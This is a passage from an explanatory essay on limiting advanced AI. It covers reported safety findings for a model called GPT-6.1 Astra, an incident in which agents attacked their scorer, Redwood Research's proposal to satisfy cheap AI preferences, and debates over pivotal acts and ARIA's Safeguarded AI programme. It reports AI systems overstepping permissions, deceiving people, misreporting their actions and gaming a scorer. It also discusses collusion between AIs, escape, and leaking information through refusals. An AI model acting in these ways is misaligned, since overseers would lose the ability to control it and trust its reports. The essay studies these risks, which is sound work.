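OpenAI found a related problem two months later in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond what it had permission to do without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas.

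Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles with the need to stay within its permitted scope. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when this was unsafe.

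An ideal agent would work until it met the threshold by permitted means, or report that it couldn't. But if developers penalise a model whenever it stops early, they may also teach it to overstep by continuing when it should ask. The Astra findings are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. The press accounts contain no failure rates, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

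### Why would an agent overstep for a finite task?

One explanation is a modest form of instrumental convergence, in which the agent works out that extra access would help it pass and so tries to get it. *Instrumental Choices* gives this some support, because agents took a permitted shortcut much less often when it no longer helped.

Another explanation is that training rewarded agents for passing tasks by any means. If a training task checks only the final result, an agent that cheats without being caught gets the same reward as one that does the work. After many such tasks, an agent might look for ways round any obstacle out of habit, without reasoning about power. This would fit Turner's later view that reward shapes what a system does instead of becoming its goal. OpenAI describes one of the models in the July incident, an internal one, as highly persistent. The Decoder's *After Hugging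 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists among METR's open questions whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

Some features of the July incident may also not carry over to other work. The task was to break into software, so attacking another computer was much closer to what OpenAI had requested than it would be for an agent designing a battery. The agents also influenced one another. Some risked their own scores in experiments to gain information for the group, which is odd for an agent that cares only about its own result. They may have come to treat the group's project as their task.

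Habit seems at least as likely an explanation for these cases as deliberate power-seeking, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign of coherent strategic planning against users. If the cause is habit, developers can try to remove it by penalising forbidden routes in training, and the large differences between models on the same tasks suggest that training can help. If the agent is instead reasoning about what will help it pass, it may respond to the penalty by hiding its use of forbidden routes better. Comparing two versions of one model, trained with and without the penalty, would help to separate these explanations, provided the test included routes that the training hadn't covered.

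### Satisfying cheap wants

If training has left a model with an unwanted desire, such as a desire for high scores, developers could satisfy it. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such desires to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

In the proposal's main example, an AI wants a training reward of 1 at the end of each task but doesn't care whether the resulting update reaches the model that people use. Developers can therefore compute the update and throw it away. They do this after every task unless they catch the AI undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work so that the AI still has a reason to try.

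To find the right payment, developers offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble. The gamble gives it a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome such as no payment. They adjust the guaranteed payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. If the best cheap outcome is worth 1 to the AI and the neutral one 0, the payment is then worth about 0.99. Suppose the AI could also try to seize its favourite outcome, and would get the neutral one if it failed. Leaving the bonus aside, it prefers to cooperate as long as:

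chance of success < 0.99 × chance that the developers pay

An AI that is 90% sure of being paid would rebel only if its chance of success were above 0.891. If its usual payment were worth only 0.2, that threshold would fall to 0.18. Unlike a threshold on the task, the payment changes the AI's reasons for acting, so it can discourage extreme means even where the task's score doesn't account for them.

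The author expects this to help most with an AI that largely wants to assist people and can't yet overpower its developers, but does careless safety research because it wants to score well. Such research is hard to check, so an AI that mainly wants a good grade can get one without doing the work properly. If its score is almost guaranteed, its wish to help might influence the work more.

The desires have to be specific, and developers must be able to satisfy them with little sacrifice. Wishes to disable monitoring or to influence the models a company actually uses don't qualify. The method for deciding how much to offer the AI also assumes that it wants something separately in each task. If it wants developers to store its weights permanently, they can't run repeated honest experiments, because they ultimately either store the weights or don't.

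Satiation can also make matters worse. Suppose 90% of an AI's motivation is a desire for reward and 10% a desire for long-term power. Once the desire for reward is satisfied, the desire for power has most of the influence over what the AI does, though the AI still has a reason to avoid being caught. The AI might also become lazy and give up after its code fails the tests several times. More training might correct this, but it could also teach the AI to be dissatisfied with rewards that used to be enough. Redwood Research doesn't expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity, and would prefer that developers avoid creating unintended desires, slowing down if necessary.

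In the July incident, developers could have guaranteed a good score to any agent that stayed within its limits and reported that its task was impossible. This would have removed much of the reason to attack the scorer, if the agents wanted the score and believed the promise. They might not have believed it, since they were already wrong about how the scorer worked. *Instrumental Choices* tried a simpler version of this idea, an approved way to report a problem, which reduced the shortcuts but did not eliminate them.

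Developers also have to find out what a model wants. The proposal's author tried the method informally on Claude Opus 4.6, offering it a choice between a $50 donation to charity, with $5 more for good work, and a chance of getting whatever cheap thing it wanted most. In one of two attempts the model reluctantly chose the donation, and in the other it rejected both options. It generally denied having preferences of its own. The author doesn't know how far to believe this, because a model might hide a desire it expects developers to disapprove of.

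## What would a pivotal act need from such a design?

Using a threshold query to design a cheaper battery would not stop another developer from building a dangerous AI the following year. Much of the interest in limited designs comes from people who hope that one safe answer could end this danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls an action that would do so a pivotal act, and he doubts that any safely limited system could provide one.

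In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, because powerful chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He argues that if the leader builds only a weak, safe AI, it won't stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. The leader therefore has to use its AI for a task that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of how powerful the real act would have to be.

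Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace appears, where a black ace is a catastrophic superintelligence and a red ace is a good one. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the dealing continues, but one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Arbital excludes such small gains because people can argue that almost any research helps a little. Some writers use the term more strictly, for an act that removes all time pressure from competing projects.

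### Why a single limited task?

Yudkowsky sees two ways to make a superhuman AI safe. Developers could build one that wants exactly what humanity would want on reflection, and let it run the world without human correction. He thinks this is far out of reach for a first attempt, because human values are too complicated to teach and nobody could correct a mistake. They could instead build an AI that doesn't share all those values but lets people correct it and doesn't take over. He considers this unworkable too, though less so than the first approach.

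With a limited task, developers only have to specify one job instead of a whole good future. People keep control of everything else and gain time to think about it. Arbital therefore treats the central question for limited AI as which pivotal act to choose, so that an AI that does it, and not certain other things, is much safer to build. The standard for success is not high, since Yudkowsky would accept an AI that completed the task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

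### Five requirements

To get a pivotal act from a bounded-output design, an operator needs all of the following:

1. The operator can write the task as a score and a threshold.
2. People or software can check whether an answer passes.
3. Any answer that passes is enough to change the situation.
4. Dangerous answers are a small share of S.
5. The task takes few enough queries that the system can't send out much information through its choices.

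A battery design can meet every requirement except the one about changing the situation. Meeting that one makes it harder to keep dangerous answers rare. Let t_pivotal be the highest threshold at which every passing answer is pivotal, and t_safe the lowest at which harmless answers still greatly outnumber dangerous ones. Since lower scores are better, the operator needs a threshold t with:

t_safe ≤ t ≤ t_pivotal

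Suppose the forecast chance that the first superintelligence will be catastrophic is 0.9, and a plan must lower it to 0.1 to count as pivotal. If harmless plans can lower it to 0.85 at best, and every plan that gets it below 0.5 involves seizing other people's computers, then no threshold for "good enough" will get a plan that is both harmless and pivotal. If many harmless plans reach 0.1, a suitable threshold exists.

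The operator can't rely on trial and error. Yudkowsky points out that nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. The operator also can't compute the score f from the text of a plan. It would be better to score a narrower task, such as designing a working brain scanner, and decide in advance whether completing it would be pivotal. That makes the output easier to check, but the approach works only if the operator has chosen the right task.

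### Is there a pivotal act that a weak system could perform?

Yudkowsky says that no AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could carry out a pivotal act. People can't stop dangerous AI projects today because the developers don't want to stop and are about as capable as those who would stop them. An AI that changed this would have to work out things that people couldn't, so it wouldn't be weak enough to be safe. He dismisses milder ideas, such as having GPT-4 improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, because other developers would carry on. He also doesn't think developers can build in only the useful part of an ability, and his example is that any algorithm that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

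This is an argument against relying on a weak system, but most of the designs in the earlier sections don't rely on one. Fischer's random filter, for instance, allows a system of any strength and limits what that system can return. Yudkowsky compares a system capable of a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain certain properties. In these designs, people would have to keep the computer sealed and the random filter in place.

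He doesn't expect a sealed computer to contain a much smarter system, however. He thinks the system could probably escape if people even looked at its outputs, especially if it had learned about people from vast amounts of internet text. A filter helps if messages that could manipulate a reader are rare among the passing answers. It can't help if people have to read a long plan and argue about it with the system before they can tell whether it passes.

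### What can people check?

Yudkowsky challenges these designs more directly by claiming that no pivotal output is "humanly checkable". If people can't perform the act today, an AI that finds a way must know something they don't, at least that a certain sequence of actions leads to the result they want. People therefore can't work out everything the sequence will do from their own knowledge. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who couldn't tell from it why the air comes out cold.

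This is too strong as a claim about checking in general. A search found a previously unknown arrangement of 841 spheres in twelve dimensions, and anyone can check it because the score depends only on the arrangement. People can also test one effect of a machine they don't understand. For example, someone from the thirteenth century could feel that an air conditioner cools the air.

But a safe plan must also have no disastrous side effects, and these are much harder to test for. Engineers had checked that refrigerators containing chlorofluorocarbons cooled food and didn't poison anyone, but the gases were used for decades before scientists discovered that they could damage the ozone layer.

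Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI plan divides the checking between people and software. He accepts that pivotal plans will probably be too complex for people to follow. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes that people check the specification and the formal world description it relies on, while proof-checking software checks the plan itself. He expects scientific principles and requirements to be vastly simpler than engineering blueprints.

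This deals with complexity but not with unknown facts. A proof that a refrigerator was safe, based on the chemistry of 1935, could have been flawless and still missed the damage to the ozone layer. Dalrymple acknowledges that nobody will know enough to prove that an unfortunate coincidence won't cause a catastrophe. He would settle for a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of one, but that limit is only as reliable as the description of the world used to calculate it. If the limit is too high, the plan stays inside the secure computer and the project fails without hurting anyone.

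One reader doubted that such checks were feasible even in principle, because the world has too many possible states. Dalrymple replied that software can derive valid limits without examining every state, but agreed that existing methods probably won't scale. He thinks the hard part is finding a general way to model the world, and wants researchers to start there.

A second AI used as the checker might collude with the AI that produced the design. Yudkowsky imagines a checker that secretly wants paperclips and a designer that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved its design. If the checker could verify that commitment, the two would have a reason to cooperate against the people relying on them. Proof-checking software has no goals, so such an offer wouldn't affect it.

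### Technology that is dangerous in anyone's hands

A commenter on Fischer's post doubted that D could be much smaller than S for anything close to a pivotal act, because most such acts involve technology that could easily take over the world. MIRI's Rob Bensinger raises a similar difficulty alongside his argument about random plans, saying that developers need a system that draws from a much narrower space of plans that are far less dangerous than the rest but still powerful enough to complete at least one world-saving task.

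Whether the commenter is right depends on what counts as a dangerous answer. Suppose an AI designs small machines that find and destroy GPUs, and they work as intended. The same technology might also let its owners, or anyone who stole it, destroy power stations. If the operator counts this as serious harm, every passing design belongs to D, so the filter can't leave any harmless ones. If the operator counts only hidden functions that the system added for its own purposes, D might still be a tiny share of S. The filter would then have worked, and the danger would come from the people who own the machines.

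### One large answer or many small ones?

An operator could try to make checking easier by splitting a large project into small questions. A brain scanner might need 10,000 components, each with its own specification and test. But the risks of the random filter add up over many queries. With the settings used earlier, 10,000 answers could carry about 25,000 characters, and the chance that at least one dangerous output gets through could reach about 1%.

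Even if every question had only one correct answer, the system could still choose whether to reply. That choice lets it send one bit per question, or about 1,250 characters over the whole project. A reader of Fischer's post thought a superintelligence might be able to conquer the world with a kilobyte of information, even delivered this awkwardly.

The reader suggested scrapping any system that refused to answer and training a replacement, but the replacements might continue a plan their predecessors had started. Fischer replied that continuing the plan would take nearly perfect coordination. Each system would have to predict which questions people could already answer by other means, because refusing to answer one of those would expose it.

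Another reader proposed starting with a very large m, so that almost nothing passes the filter, and lowering it until the system answers. This works with an honest system, but a deceptive one could stay silent until a dangerous output passed. In the running example, about one dangerous output passes the filter on average when m falls to 2^20. If the operator asks for the whole scanner in one query, the system has far fewer chances to send information, but someone then has to check the entire design at once.

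### The candidate tasks

Arbital sorts some possible achievements by whether they would be pivotal. The last column adds a rough judgement of whether anyone could check an answer before using it.

| Achievement | Pivotal, according to Arbital? | Could anyone check it before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann Hypothesis | No | Yes, if the proof is formal |
| Curing cancer | No | Partly, through trials |
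| Gene therapy that gives everyone an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline | Partly, through long trials |
| Making the best people much smarter than anyone today | Potentially | Partly, through long trials |
| Uploading researchers and running them at high speed | Potentially | Partly, by testing the scanner and the copies |
| Preventing every hostile superintelligence | Potentially | No, only by forecasting |

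The only achievement that people could fully check in advance is one Arbital doesn't consider pivotal. The table is too short to prove that fully checkable achievements are never pivotal, but it fits Yudkowsky's claim.

Arbital describes an oracle that may output only formal proofs of theorems chosen in advance. Software checks each proof and then deletes it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This gives the oracle very little room to manipulate them, but nobody has found a theorem whose provability would save the world. Arbital says MIRI would make such oracles a high priority if someone found one. Better mathematics might help alignment research, but many other things contribute to that research.

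Software has verified the steps, so anyone who reads the proofs only has to confirm that each formal statement means what it appears to mean. But even if an AI proved hundreds of new theorems this way, other developers could still build whatever they had planned to build. A commenter on Fischer's post likewise objected that producing formal proofs isn't pivotal.

**Brain emulation and enhancement.** Arbital's main example is an AI that designs a device to scan human brains and run them as software. Its operators upload 50 researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal, so each gets more than 27 years of thinking time per day. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, but they could spend decades or centuries on it and check their work without hurrying. Arbital considers this pivotal because they would be the only uploads, so their work would not be just one more contribution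 to a large research field.

The operator could specify a maximum simulation error, but couldn't measure it without building the device and copying someone. Low error on short tests also wouldn't guarantee that a person stayed sane after a thousand subjective years. Arbital lists a very detailed brain scan as a possible cause of catastrophe, because it could reveal how the brain's algorithms work and lead someone to build a misaligned AI based on them. The random filter can't remove this risk if every successful scanner produces such a scan. People would also have to trust the uploaded researchers with an enormous advantage over everyone else.

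Making people smarter by biological means would give them a smaller advantage, but the work divides more naturally into parts that a laboratory can test. A reader of Fischer's post thought, with some doubt, that much of the core research could be specified well enough for a formal checker. But although an operator can quickly check whether a molecule binds to its target, its effects on a person's judgement may take years to appear. Arbital's standard also requires the treatment to make the best people significantly smarter than anyone alive. An expensive method that adds five IQ points and doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart wouldn't count.

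**Alignment research.** The operator could skip the uploads and ask the AI how to build a safe superintelligence. The answer might be quite short. Yudkowsky thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple ideas that actually work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares these ideas to the ReLU, a function now common in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero:

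ReLU(x) = max(x, 0)

Researchers spent decades using a function that was more complicated than the ReLU and worked much worse. Once someone suggested the ReLU, they could test it by training a network. A method for aligning a superintelligence is much harder to test, because some failures may appear only when a system is capable enough to deceive or overpower people. The method could pass every test on weaker systems and then fail the first time it mattered. It would also be a good place for a misaligned system to hide a flaw, since people would use the method to build that system's successor.

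Some parts of the research are easier to check. An operator could ask the AI to find a bug in a safety test, or to prove that a training program meets its specification. Such answers would be useful and fit a bounded-output design well, but each is a small contribution to a large field, and Arbital's definition of a pivotal act excludes such contributions. Together they might be pivotal if they added up to a complete solution, but someone would still have to judge whether it was complete.

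### Who should perform the act?

Even a perfectly checked plan needs someone to carry it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to plans in which one developer uses its AI to force all the others to stop, through hacking, sabotage, propaganda or threats. He accepts that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world lets every project continue. But he denies that the first developer to build a safe AI should therefore use it to attack the others' hardware.

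His main reason is that the developer doesn't have to do everything itself. Long before the developer can perform a pivotal act, it will probably have surprising capabilities that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. Critch agrees that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AI loose on the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan this.

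He also thinks the intention does harm years before anyone can act on it. A team that plans to attack its competitors will find it hard to work with other institutions, and its members may come to distrust one another. Competitors who learn of the plan will fear for their safety and take more risks to build a powerful AI first. If the team does succeed, it will feel pressure to use its AI quickly. The AI might also be deceptive, so even letting it prescribe such an act is risky, an objection that applies directly to a system that only writes plans.

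The most common reply in the discussion was that Critch expects too much of institutions. People who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which most organisations don't take the danger seriously. Telling them it's a job for the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. One commenter suspected that most supporters of pivotal acts know their plan is unlikely to succeed but think regulation is even less likely to. Another said that a group with less political ability needs more technical ability, and vice versa. A realistic strategy would need some of both.

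A broader objection is that complex problems are rarely solved by one dramatic act, and that history offers no example of a pivotal act. Defenders answer that advanced AI is a new kind of event, so we can't use a rule of thumb drawn from other events to tell whether AI is an exception.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes reaching the same result through many institutions instead. His example is an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that can disable computers running rogue AIs. He would call this a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it, and a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone. He expects a process to be safer because it changes the world in stages and frightens fewer people. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act is pivotal, and treats this as a reason not to want any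 single group to attempt a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do about countries that refused. He had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are. Critch had asked readers to assume that the immune system would be pivotal, so his post doesn't settle whether a detailed version would be gentler. Another commenter thought that software that could recognise rogue AIs would be so complex that a superhuman hacker could probably break into it.

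For a threshold query, spreading the work among institutions helps with some of the requirements. Each institution can ask for its own part and check it, and nobody gets a weapon against the others from any single answer. But the number of queries grows, and somebody still has to judge whether the parts will work together.

### Dalrymple's process and what became of it

Dalrymple has the most detailed proposal for a pivotal process that uses bounded outputs. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he proposes using AI to prevent catastrophes and perhaps complete a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, rather than to create a good future. People would use the extra time to work out how to align an AI with human values. He agrees that his proposal requires dangerous capabilities, so governments would have to negotiate the objectives and control the large amounts of computing hardware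 that such systems need. These hardware controls, more than any single plan from the AI, would stop others from building an unsafe system first.

ARIA, the British research agency, launched its Safeguarded AI programme to develop the technical side. In early 2024, the programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only through a verified gatekeeper. By late 2025 the plan had begun to change. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected. The programme had been about to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper, but he now expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without that work.

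By May 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over as programme director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser, and ARIA had moved the £18 million intended for training AI models to mathematical tools that anyone can use. That month, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would now concentrate on making society more resilient. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper does little to restrain such systems if people can use them without it.

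The revised programme has £59 million and will end in 2027. It starts with cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists rolling funding for that work. As a demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An American military research programme showed about a decade ago that formal proofs can make software much more secure, and AI may make the proofs far less work to produce.

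A firewall like this suits a threshold query well because the specification can be precise and a small trusted program can check the proof. The proof covers every case the specification describes, so it is harder to game than a set of tests. Ammann warns that as the proofs grow, more depends on the specification and its assumptions, which people still have to examine. Yudkowsky's argument about checking doesn't apply here, because it concerns pivotal acts that people can't perform today. People already know how to verify software, but they have never had enough skilled labour to do it for most of the world's systems.

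Secure infrastructure would make some attacks by a rogue AI harder, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a rogue AI. It is one contribution among many by Arbital's standard, and ARIA doesn't describe it as anything more.

Dalrymple has become less hopeful about the guarantees. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reports him saying in January 2026 that economic pressure left too little time to develop the science that would make advanced systems reliable. He thought the next best thing was to control and reduce the harm they might do. Yet in a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he puts the risk of doom at 5%, lower than before, and places more hope in AI systems coming to recognise moral truths. His optimism therefore no longer depends mainly on checking their plans.

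### An international halt instead

MIRI has also moved away from pivotal acts. It once planned for a minimal aligned AI that would perform one, but between 2020 and 2022 it acknowledged that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. Since 2023 it has prioritised policy and public communication, and its research now mainly supports the case for an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

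This is more consistent with *AGI Ruin* than it may seem. Yudkowsky wrote there that if the leading developers all held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. A halt is meant to stop both. It needs no superhuman plan that people would have to check, but it needs the political agreement that Critch's critics thought unattainable and that Ammann considers less likely than before.

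A halt would also change what people need from a threshold query. Fischer said that his method doesn't solve global coordination, and that it would be most useful if humanity coordinated or the first developer had time to proceed very carefully. With competitors no longer racing ahead, an answer could be useful without being pivotal, and operators could choose thresholds that ordinary plans can meet. But a strict halt would forbid the superhuman systems that could answer the hardest questions, so operators would have to rely on weaker systems unless governments agreed on an exception.
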